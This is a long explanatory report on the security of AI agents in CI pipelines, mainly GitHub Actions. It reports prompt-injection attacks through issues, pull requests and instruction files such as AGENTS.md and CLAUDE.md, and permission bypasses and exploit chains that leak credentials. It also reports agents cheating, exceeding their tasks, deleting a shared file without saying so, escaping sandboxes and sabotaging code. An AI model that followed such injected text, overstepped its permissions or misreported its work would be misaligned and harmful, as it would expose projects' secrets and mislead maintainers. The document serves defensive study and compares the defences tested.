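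The hold seems to have done less against wfx-loot. The 1,835 repositories where the stealer ran were presumably mostly public, since outside researchers could see them. GitHub's announcement doesn't say how GitHub chooses which runs to hold, and Zorz's account of the campaign doesn't mention the hold, so the reason for the difference is unclear. It may be that Gheist added an unfamiliar workflow each time, while some of the wfx-loot malware ran inside workflows and scripts the project already used, which would probably be harder for a filter to recognise as suspicious.

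The hold also depends on whoever reviews the run. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that owners still have to decide who reviews held runs and what evidence reviewers should ask for. Gheist's commits carried the name of the token's owner, so a reviewer may see what looks like a colleague's routine change. Asking the colleague whether they made the change is a better check than looking at the name.

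### Rules about who can start a workflow

GitHub's workflow execution protections let administrators restrict who may trigger workflows, through actor rules, and which events may do so, through event rules. GitHub checks both before a run begins. An administrator can apply the rules across a whole organisation, so one badly written workflow file doesn't undo them. GitHub released the protections as a preview on 18 June and made them generally available on 17 September, according to *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026).

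Before this, anyone with permission to write code could also run it in CI. Now a company can let 40 developers push code but allow only its four release managers to start the deployment workflow. A token stolen from one of the other 36 would no longer be enough to start a deployment. The final version can also apply a rule to a single workflow file, so all 40 developers can still run the tests.

GitHub's rules check who started a run and which event started it, but not what the workflow file contains. If an attacker starts a run with a release manager's stolen token, it passes both checks even if the attacker has modified the file. GitHub's claim that the protections "close that gap" is therefore too strong, since the gap in question is that an attacker with write access can modify a workflow file and run it.

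Actor rules also give little protection to small projects, where the same person usually writes the code and runs it. About five in six of the wfx-loot probes went to repositories that the compromised account owned. Those owners would almost certainly have put themselves on the list of allowed actors.

### The block on `pull_request_target`

The default block on `pull_request_target` applies to an earlier stage of these attacks, in which attackers use that trigger to steal credentials that give write access. They did this at SpotBugs before the tj-actions attack. The block wouldn't have stopped Gheist or wfx-loot, whose operators already had write access.

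The trigger is common. Nesbitt found 7,025 repositories of Python packages with triggers that the checker zizmor classes as dangerous. This is an upper bound on the number an attacker could exploit, because the search couldn't cover settings outside the workflow files. Datadog Security Labs' *Case for GitHub Actions security* reports that 38% of organisations had a workflow with either this kind of problem or one that lets outside text run as part of a script.

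GitHub tested the block for two hours on both 9 and 16 November so that owners could see which of their workflows would fail. Permanent enforcement was due to start on 2 December for public repositories. As of 5 December, GitHub doesn't appear to have confirmed that the block took effect or announced another delay. Maintainers who rely on it should check the policy page in their repository's settings.

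Owners who need the trigger can allow it for specific workflow files. Projects that use an agent to review strangers' pull requests have a strong reason to do this, because the agent needs its model key. So in some of the workflows that keep the old behaviour, an agent will read text from strangers.

### Lockfiles for actions

A workflow can also change while its file stays the same, as happened to projects that used the tj-actions and Trivy actions. Someone with write access to a popular action can in effect edit part of every workflow that calls it. Nesbitt counted 85,774 Python package repositories that call at least one action without fixing its exact version. This count is again an upper bound on the number at risk.

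Lockfiles, generally available since 28 October, fix those versions. A project can add its workflows to the lockfile one at a time, and GitHub then requires every action that an added workflow depends on to be in the file. Administrators can make lockfiles compulsory with a policy. Without such a policy, lockfiles protect only projects whose maintainers install GitHub's tool and generate the file, so the protection will probably spread more slowly than the approval hold did.

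A lockfile doesn't show that an action is safe. GitHub tells owners to review each dependency before they lock it, because a project that locks a malicious version will keep running it. Locked versions also go out of date. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, can propose a new version and the matching lockfile entry in the same pull request. A maintainer who merges these updates without reading them gives up much of the lockfile's protection.

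The lockfile protects a project from changes in other people's repositories. But it is stored in the project's own repository, so someone who can write to that repository can change it along with the workflow.

### What an agent can change for later jobs

An agent that can edit workflow files can affect jobs that run long after its own, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to get a failing build to pass, and the agent changes the workflow so that a failed test no longer stops the release. The platform destroys the agent's runner a minute later, but if the change reaches the main branch, every later release will go out even if its tests fail. People may not notice until users report a bug.

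A change to an instruction file would last in the same way, but it would influence later agents instead of later scripts.

GitHub's access tokens and apps need a separate permission to change workflow files. An owner can withhold it from an agent, and most agents don't need it. Withholding it prevents the mistake in the example, at least in that form, but the agent can still affect later jobs because workflows run code from the rest of the repository. A typical test workflow installs the project's packages, runs a build script and then runs the tests, and a coding agent may edit all of these as part of its normal work. The attackers behind wfx-loot put malware in such scripts as well as in workflow files.

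An agent that couldn't change anything CI runs would be nearly useless for programming, since even the tests it writes are code that CI runs. Owners can instead require a person to review the agent's code before CI runs it with valuable credentials.

### Restrictions on running an agent's code

GitHub has built several checks on when workflows can run. In a June entry in its *actions Archives*, GitHub announced that pull requests created by its built-in automation account could run a project's workflows once a user approved them. It describes the approval as a security measure for generated code.

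In March, GitHub relaxed the equivalent check for its own Copilot coding agent by making approval optional for workflows on Copilot's pull requests. CurrentStack's *GitHub Actions Copilot Approval Changes and CI Trust Governance* argues that companies should treat this as a decision about trust, not only convenience, and should require approval based on how risky the run is. That seems right, since running Copilot's code without approval is reasonable in a test job that has no secrets but much less so in a job with a cloud key.

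Actor rules are another way to do this, because administrators can apply them to Copilot and GitHub apps as well as to people. A company could let an agent push code but not trigger any workflow, so a maintainer would have to start the tests and could read the change first. But once the maintainer merges the change, later runs start in the maintainer's name or on a schedule, and the rule no longer affects the agent's code. The review before the merge is therefore the last guaranteed chance for a person to stop that code, so the reviewer needs to check build scripts and test settings as carefully as the program itself.

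GitHub Agentic Workflows, the separate tool for building agent jobs, has stricter defaults. The agent's own job has read-only access, and separate jobs with narrower permissions make any changes. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections don't cover write permissions that a maintainer gives the agent directly, or custom jobs that the maintainer adds. An agent in a project that uses the tool can therefore still end up able to change what later jobs run.

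## Why an agent in the job behaves differently from a script

Premise 4 is that a running job does only what its workflow file specifies. For a job made of scripts, this is usually close to true. The runner executes the listed commands in order, so a maintainer can learn what the job will do with its token by reading those commands and the scripts they call. Malicious packages and altered actions make the premise false, but only after somebody has changed code.

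An agent in a CI job can do things the maintainers didn't intend even when nobody has changed their code. It chooses its steps while the job is running, and its choices depend on the issues, comments, files and error messages it reads. Maintainers can therefore tell from the workflow file what the agent could do, but not what it will do.

A script that labels new issues might add the label "bug" whenever a title contains the word "crash". A stranger can trick it into adding the wrong label, but nothing worse. An agent can also recognise a bug report that says the window "just vanishes", which is why projects use agents for this. But this only works if the stranger's wording can affect what the agent does next, which could be anything its tools and permissions allow.

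### Strangers' code and strangers' sentences

GitHub's rules for pull requests are mainly meant to keep strangers' code away from secrets. An issue or comment contains nothing for the runner to execute, so a job that handles one can hold a write token and secrets without breaking those rules. This is reasonable if a script handles the text, but an agent may follow instructions in it.

Scripts have a related weakness. If a workflow pastes an issue's title directly into a script, the title can become part of the program. The usual remedy is to pass the title in a separate variable, which works because the shell has strict rules for telling commands from data. A language model has no such rules, so when it receives the maintainers' task and a stranger's issue as text, it has to judge which parts are instructions. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) reports that Google's issue-sorting workflow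 for Gemini CLI used the separate-variable remedy, but researchers at Aikido could still steer its agent.

Restricting who can start the agent helps, but it doesn't limit whose text the agent reads. When a maintainer asks an agent to summarise a discussion, the maintainer passes the check, and the agent reads comments from everyone who took part.

### Steering, mistakes and overreach

An agent may do something its maintainers didn't want for three reasons. Someone else may have steered it through text it read. It may have made a mistake, such as misjudging which files the task covered. Or it may have knowingly exceeded its task, for example by breaking a rule in order to finish.

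Steering, mistakes and overreach may look the same in the log, but they need different remedies. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent prevents most steering but not mistakes. A clearer prompt may prevent a mistake but does little about an agent that disregards its prompt. Researchers have demonstrated steering in the vendors' own workflows, and attackers have used it, but the evidence on overreach comes mostly from tests outside CI.

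### Agentic workflow injection

Wang and colleagues use the term "agentic workflow injection" for the flaw that lets an outsider steer the agent. It occurs when text the outsider controls enters the agent's input and influences what the agent, or a later part of the workflow, does with the workflow's permissions. They define an outsider as someone who can open issues and pull requests and write comments, but can't change workflow files, settings or secrets.

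The flaw has two forms. In prompt-to-agent injection, the text reaches an agent that has tools, and the agent uses them as the outsider wants. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences what the model returns, and a later script acts on that output. This second form works even when the model has no tools, though a maintainer may think a model that only returns text is harmless.

In Codex's issue-labelling workflow, the agent that read strangers' issues had tools, and a second job acted on its answer. A wrong label does little damage, but other workflows use a model's output to edit files or run commands.

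Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI to find out how common the flaw is. It analyses workflow files without running them, marking every value an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and following it through variables, prompts and job outputs. If marked text enters a prompt, the program also marks everything the model returns. It reports a workflow when no effective check stops marked text from reaching an agent with tools or a script that can change something. A rule that only maintainers can start the job counts as a check, but an instruction to ignore injections doesn't, because the model reads it together with the text it is supposed to guard against.

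They ran the program on the 13,392 workflows they had collected. It found a path for outsiders' text in 881 workflows and reported the 519 that had no effective check. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable, or about one in 27 of all the workflows. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, but the owners hadn't fixed them.

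Prompt-to-script injection was much the more common form, with 419 cases against 103 for prompt-to-agent, including 26 workflows that had both. In 429 cases the text came from an issue's title or body. The cases were spread unevenly among the actions that projects use to call a model:

| Action | Built-in setting for who can start it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
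| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

By default, the Claude Code and Codex actions run only for people with write access. Their low shares suggest that a safe default works better than leaving the check to each workflow's author. The wider figures support this, since a check built into the action protected 335 of the 881 workflows, while only 56 had an effective check added by their authors. Yet only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions in the study had a built-in check.

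The default is probably only one reason for the difference. Many projects seem to use AI Inference to summarise new issues, so their workflows read strangers' text by design. Maintainers responded to 26 of the researchers' reports, and seven of those concerned files named `summary.yml`, which suggests that owners had copied a common template.

"Exploitable" here means that an outsider's text could reach something that matters, not that anyone had attacked the project or that an attack would do serious damage. In 391 cases the workflow could change something on GitHub, which includes adding a label or posting a comment. In 307 it could run shell commands or other tools. Some workflows might fail in practice, for example because a secret was missing.

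The study also probably missed some vulnerable workflows. It tracked text that a workflow puts into a prompt, but an agent can also receive just an issue's number and fetch the text itself. Wang and colleagues recommend this design as safer, but Daelman gives reason to doubt that it is. Aikido found it "almost always possible" to leak a privileged token when a project let anyone start the Claude Code Action, even if Claude had collected the text with its own tools.

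The researchers prioritized reporting 187 new flaws in repositories that showed some sign of use, but 102 of those repositories offered no private way to report a vulnerability. They formally reported the other 85, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 by the time the study appeared.

### From a label to the release pipeline

A prompt injection in Codex's labelling workflow could do much more harm than produce a wrong label. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how they started with such an injection and gained control of the pipeline that publishes Codex's official npm package. Developers download that package millions of times a month, and an attacker with that control could have altered a future release.

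Two assumptions about isolation proved wrong. The sandbox didn't confine the code that the researchers got the agent to run, and a poisoned cache connected the labelling job to the release pipeline, much as one probably did at Cline. Wang and colleagues excluded both sandbox escapes and cache poisoning from their study, so their count of 496 workflows that outsiders could get into is little help in judging how far an intruder could go.

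### Flaws in the vendors' own workflows

Aikido used the name PromptPwnd for the pattern in which one job combines untrusted text, an agent with powerful tools, and valuable credentials. It found the pattern in GitHub and GitLab pipelines and said that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Aikido sells a product that detects such flaws, but its main example was a real workflow in Google's Gemini CLI repository.

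The agent in that workflow sorted issues and had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a job token that could write to issues and pull requests. When Aikido tested the workflow in a private copy with test credentials, the agent published the credentials in the text of an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Wang and colleagues also found the flaw in an example workflow that Google supplied with its Gemini CLI Action. Google has since fixed that workflow too.

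A check on who can start an agent can be flawed. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes such a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which was supposed to run only for people with write access. The check also accepted every GitHub app, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had approved any app that could start the workflow. That assumption was false for public repositories, so an outsider could start the agent in one of its two modes, steer it, and obtain a credential that could change the repository's code and workflow files.

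The repository for the Claude Code Action used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by making the action reject apps by default. The article followed on 1 June.

RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any user start the agent, and many projects had copied the workflow. Anthropic's documentation described this setting as risky but allowed it for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling. RyotaK argues that even those jobs hold a model key, and that permission to write to issues lets an attacker edit or delete other people's issues.

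Fixing this took longer, with several rounds of changes and new bypasses between February and April. Anthropic stopped the action from publishing a summary of the agent's work by default, removed credentials from the environment of programs that Claude starts, and restricted the tool that fetches issues. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, still advises against opening the agent to everyone.

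### Mistakes that outlast the runner

An agent can misuse its permissions even when no attacker is involved. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) analyses "benign but fallible" agents, which try to follow their instructions but may misunderstand them. Such an agent inherits whatever credentials and network access its environment provides, whether or not the task requires them.

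Goel tested an agent based on GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, on a task that required only reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent used the shell anyway. Ten runs are too few to establish an exact rate, and using the shell did no harm in itself. But a wrong shell command can do more damage than a tool that only writes files, because it can affect everything the job can reach.

An agent's mistakes in code outlast the runner if a maintainer merges them. Daniel Vaughan's *Trust but verify* (2026) summarises a study by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, who found at least one sign of weak security in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests from five coding agents. Of these weaknesses, 82.3% concerned the supply chain, such as installing a package without specifying its exact version. If a maintainer merges a change like this, later jobs may download a different version of the package from the one the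 project tested.

People also leave actions unpinned. Nesbitt counted more than 85,000 Python package repositories with unpinned actions, and people presumably wrote most of them, so the 38.9% figure doesn't show that agents are worse. But an agent can open many more pull requests than one person, and each needs a careful review.

An agent's mistake can also affect other steps in the same job. OpenAI therefore recommends running Codex as the last step, so that later steps don't inherit unexpected changes. This doesn't help if the workflow passes Codex's answer to another job, which may act on the answer even if it's wrong.

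### Agents that exceed their task

An agent sometimes breaks a rule to get a task done without being steered to do so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string inside a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat, but every model it tested tried to at least some of the time.

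The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the model it used to search the records may have missed some attempts. Cheating rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

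It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules. But in some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, so a maintainer who asks a CI agent whether it kept to its task may get an unreliable answer.

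In one run, the task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage. An agent in CI can also face an impossible task, such as fixing a test that fails only because another company's server is down. If the agent starts a program on an outside service, destroying the runner doesn't stop that program.

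More recent tests show that the choice of model makes a large difference to how often agents cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests agents running on 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Switching models can therefore change an agent's behavior greatly, even if the rest of the workflow file stays the same.

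In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which closely resembles CI, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Running the next job on a new runner wouldn't restore the file.

Neither set of tests shows how often agents exceed their tasks in real pipelines. AISI's tasks required hacking within limits, which may make hacking outside them more tempting. Gray Swan's scenarios test for cheating, but many CI jobs offer little reason to cheat. For example, an agent that sorts issues has no score to improve. A project that runs GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 times a month therefore can't assume it will see eight cases of cheating. The tests do show that premise 4 can fail without an attacker, and that an agent may break a rule in its prompt.

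Deliberate sabotage is a more extreme possibility. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code. Such experiments can show that a model is capable of sabotage, but not how likely it is in a project's build. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have overreached against real targets, getting out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacking into companies.

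### Text that carries influence to the next machine

An agent's context, the text it is working from, disappears with the runner unless something saves it. But agents also read and write text in places that outlast the runner, such as repositories, issues and saved settings. A sentence there can influence an agent on a new machine with no leftover files or processes.

A misleading line probably has the most influence in an instruction file. If a maintainer merges one into AGENTS.md, every later Codex run that loads the file starts with it. The line may be much harder to spot than malicious code because it can look like any other project rule. NVIDIA recommends protecting AGENTS.md and monitoring for unexpected file changes.

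A flaw in OpenAI's own Codex repository shows how an attacker can use an instruction file to influence one run of an agent through another. Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented the flaw at Black Hat in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that a workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. An attacker could influence what the first run wrote to AGENTS.md, and the second run trusted the file.

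OpenAI fixed this by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs. The influence had passed through a shared workspace, so separate machines were the right remedy, as long as the second job doesn't receive the altered file as an artifact or a commit. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. That is sensible, but the file's role is awkward because its purpose is to give the agent instructions to follow.

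Meged found related flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and tested all three agents in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. In each agent, one component marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that mark while using more authority. Google rated the Gemini CLI flaw 10, the maximum severity score, and redesigned how the tool determines what to trust when no person is present.

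Saved settings and conversations can also carry text between machines. Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" option stores a user's approvals in a file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories, and another 1,160 in older versions of repositories, shared settings files and saved agent conversations. The files came from developers' computers, not CI runners. But a CI job that checks out the repository receives a copy, and an agent that reads an old conversation may pick up instructions or mistakes from it.

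Nobody has to merge an issue or comment before an agent can read it. An agent may read a stranger's comment days after it was posted, when a maintainer asks for help with the same issue. Agents also post comments, and if one repeats a stranger's claim, the next may give the claim more weight because it comes from the project's bot.

Someone can also change an issue after a trusted person has written it. RyotaK found that an outsider who had obtained a token from the issue-sorting job could edit a maintainer's issue before another Claude job read it. The second job checked who had created the issue, so it treated the outsider's words as the maintainer's. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow has started, but the agent still reads comments that strangers wrote before the maintainer asked for help.

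## Live tests of agents in pipelines and of the defences

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far separately, in different setups, which makes it hard to compare agents or judge how much a defence helps. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source framework, to run the same attacks against several agents in real GitHub workflows. They published the first version in June 2026 and revised it in November.

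For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, adds a workflow with its secrets, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. GitHub then runs the job as it would for any project. When the job ends, GitInject records what happened and deletes the repository. To judge most attacks, it checks for an effect on GitHub, such as a comment that contains a credential. When the attack's goal is a misleading review, a language model judges the result. The researchers checked each of these verdicts by hand.

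Isbarov and colleagues studied eleven attacks on five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks try to steal credentials, make a reviewer overlook a flaw, list the owner's private repositories, or run up the owner's bill for the model. The researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, running each five times per model, and 15 worked on at least one model.

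No person approved a run before the agent started, so the results apply to projects that let agents handle strangers' contributions automatically. The results also depend on the workflow trigger. Google's example workflow uses `pull_request`, but the researchers switched it to `pull_request_target` so that a job started by a fork's pull request could access the model key. GitHub's default block on that trigger, if now in force, would stop the modified workflow in public repositories without an exception. The Claude and Codex review workflows ran on `pull_request`, where a fork's job gets no secrets, so a stranger could reach those agents only if the project supplies the model key in some other way.

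### Why live runs matter

Most security tests for agents use a simulator, which gives the model imitation tools and prepared results. Simulators are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but they leave out most of what is on a real runner, such as the job token that the checkout step stores or the instruction files that the agent loads at startup.

Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a set of their attacks in three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, to compare the results with live runs. They compared 69 channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task such as reviewing a pull request. Of these, 14 succeeded in live runs. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 (71.4%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

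These rates partly reflect the choice of attacks. Six of the ten attack tasks depended on something that exists only on a real runner, so the simulators were bound to miss them. The comparison shows that a clean result in a simulator is weak evidence that a pipeline is safe, but it doesn't show that simulators miss 71% of attacks in general.

Attacks that work in a simulator can also fail in practice. Two of the ten tasks worked in simulation but not on GitHub, one because the agent's sandbox withheld a credential and the other because it blocked outbound traffic. In another case, a language model suggested an attack on an agent that repairs failed builds. The attack worked in all five live runs from the repository owner's account, causing the agent to move a release label to unreviewed code. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the job never ran, because GitHub doesn't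 supply the pull request details that the workflow checks for. They dropped the attack from the study. Similar platform rules may also protect some of the 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable based on their files.

### Two routes to the same agent

An outsider can put misleading text in the description of a pull request or issue, or in an instruction file that the pull request adds or changes. The agent treats a description as material to work on, but it treats an instruction file as guidance from the project's owner. The checkout step fetches the project with the outsider's change merged in, so the agent can load the outsider's instruction file before any maintainer has accepted it.

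GitInject tested two attacks through instruction files, one to get a credential into a public comment and the other to make the agent overlook a security flaw in the pull request. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, excluding the attack on the owner's bill.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
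| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed the attacks in both instruction files. Each comparison used the same model and workflow, so the difference came from where the attack was placed. For example, a request to reveal the Gemini key failed in every run when placed in the pull request's description but succeeded in every run when placed in GEMINI.md.

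Training a model to distrust strangers' descriptions therefore doesn't protect a pipeline that presents a stranger's file as the owner's. Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the agent's software has loaded the file, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted, perhaps because they classified the requests themselves as suspicious. The study can't show whether their resistance came from greater capability, different training or something else. Google's most capable model in the study followed the instructions in both files.

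Each attack on GitHub either worked in all five runs or failed in all five, which is unusually consistent for language models. The researchers also tried ten rewordings of each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the results depended on exact wording. All ten rewordings of the attack in an instruction file worked, and all ten of the attack in a description failed.

With only five runs, the researchers estimate that an attack that failed every time could have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that always worked could have a rate as low as 57%. An outsider may be able to try more than five times on a public project. The clean results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 therefore don't establish that these models are safe with a stranger's instruction file, even against the two attacks in the study.

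The attack that runs up the repository owner's bill worked in all four workflows where the researchers tried it, including those with newer models. It asks the agent to do a lot of ordinary work, so a model has little to recognise as malicious. One pull request cost $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred would cost between $32 and $111, which is a nuisance for most companies but could use up a volunteer project's budget.

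### GitLab and Hugging Face

An agent could load a stranger's instruction file on any platform that checks out the contributor's version of a project. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face. Both succeeded through CLAUDE.md in all five runs on each platform, as they had on GitHub.

Pull request text was as ineffective on GitLab as on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it caused a credential leak in all five runs and misled the reviewer in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's guidance, but they didn't examine it closely enough to confirm this. The same model can therefore be much easier to steer on one platform than on another.

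The researchers wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves. They didn't test Jenkins, self-hosted runners or GitLab's own agent, GitLab Duo.

### What each defence stops

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences that a maintainer can add to a workflow. They used the nine attacks that arrive in pull requests and five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code, missing tests or outdated documentation. The ordinary tasks show how much useful work a defence prevents.

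| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Checkout doesn't store the job token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Agent can comment but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Outside authors refused | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Inexpensive combination: no stored token, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
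| Inexpensive combination, with outside authors also refused | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The researchers paired each attack with a workflow and model on which it had already worked, and some of these were old. The nine successes without a defence therefore don't mean that every project is open to all nine attacks. A project that uses Claude Opus 4.7 is less vulnerable to begin with.

The easiest defence to add is a one-line setting, `persist-credentials: false`. By default, the checkout action leaves the job token on the runner's disk for later steps to use, and an agent that can read files may find it there. The setting blocked three attacks without affecting any ordinary review. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, whether or not it runs an agent. However, a job that later pushes changes needs another way to get a credential, and the setting doesn't protect the model key.

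Restricting the agent's tools blocked all four attacks that steal credentials, because each relied on running shell commands. It also prevented the one ordinary review that needed the shell. Removing Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, blocked all six attacks that used instruction files, but the agent then couldn't review the project's documentation. With all three measures combined, the agent still completed four of the five reviews, so restricting tools and removing files presumably prevented the same one.

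Refusing pull requests from outside authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It would not protect against an attacker with a stolen account or a misleading instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. It would also harm an open-source project more than the table suggests. It prevented only one of the five test reviews, but in practice it would end automatic review for every volunteer who isn't on the trusted list, and maintainers need the most help with those contributions.

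With only five ordinary reviews, a single failure lowers the score by a fifth, so these figures are too coarse to rank defences with similar scores. The inexpensive combination is still a reasonable starting point, because it blocked seven attacks, including every credential theft. It did not stop one misleading review or the attack that runs up the bill. Limiting pull request size would make that last attack less expensive, but would also turn away some large legitimate changes.

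### Why a misled review is hard to prevent

Four of the nine attacks tried to make the agent overlook a flaw. Controls on tokens, tools and egress can't block these attacks, because none of them needed a stolen credential, a shell command or a connection to an unknown server. The agent read the change and posted a comment, as the workflow intended, but the comment left out the most important finding.

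In one test, a pull request added a security module with a deliberate weakness. Claude reported the weakness when the repository had no instruction file, but when the repository had a misleading CLAUDE.md, it reported only minor issues and described the weak code as acceptable. A maintainer who saw only the second review would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

If the agent can comment but not merge, a person has to accept the change, even when the agent has been misled. All four attacks still produced a misleading review, and a busy maintainer may merge a change because the agent found nothing wrong. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) notes that a vulnerability missed at review can persist for years.

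Removing instruction files stopped three of the four misleading reviews. The fourth came from the text of the pull request, which the agent has to read to review it. In GitInject's tests, that attack worked only on GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a better model would probably help more against it than another restriction on the workflow.

### Later tests on newer models

The newest models tested in GitInject are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan tested for cheating. Nobody appears to have repeated GitInject's instruction-file attacks on the newer models in live pipelines, but several studies cover parts of the question.

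The best evidence on attacks through issues and pull requests comes from Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a project's own triage, review or CI agent. The search left out attacks in visible text and instruction files, so the true number is higher.

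Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models. Four of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, never did what the attacker wanted. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied fully or partly with eight attacks (19%), seven of which targeted agents that sort issues. Projects have a good reason to choose a small model for that work, since the agent runs on every new issue.

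This fits GitInject's finding that newer models mostly resist attacks in descriptions. But the replay used imitation tools and a single response from each model, so it has the weaknesses that GitInject found in simulators. It tests whether a model follows the injected instructions, and can't show what a real runner would have exposed or blocked. Resistance also had a drawback, because Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet 5.5 for 16, and in a real pipeline those issues would have gone unsorted.

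None of the models complied once the researchers removed the hidden text. GitHub's Copilot agent already filters out hidden text, but other projects can't always do the same safely, because many use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 of these comments in 178 projects, including 47 that recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write similar text, and if a script acts on it without checking the author, the model's resistance doesn't matter. The researchers saw no attack that copied a project's real hidden comments. They recommend filtering by author, so a project keeps its own hidden comments and drops those from strangers.

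*IssueTrojanBench* (2026) presents a less reassuring result from a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University. They turned six issues from two open-source projects into 696 malicious variants and reported a 79% success rate. A likely reason for the contrast is that a developer who asks an agent to fix an issue wants it to act on what the issue says, whereas an agent that only chooses a label has less reason to do so. Strong results for triage may therefore not carry over to agents that write code.

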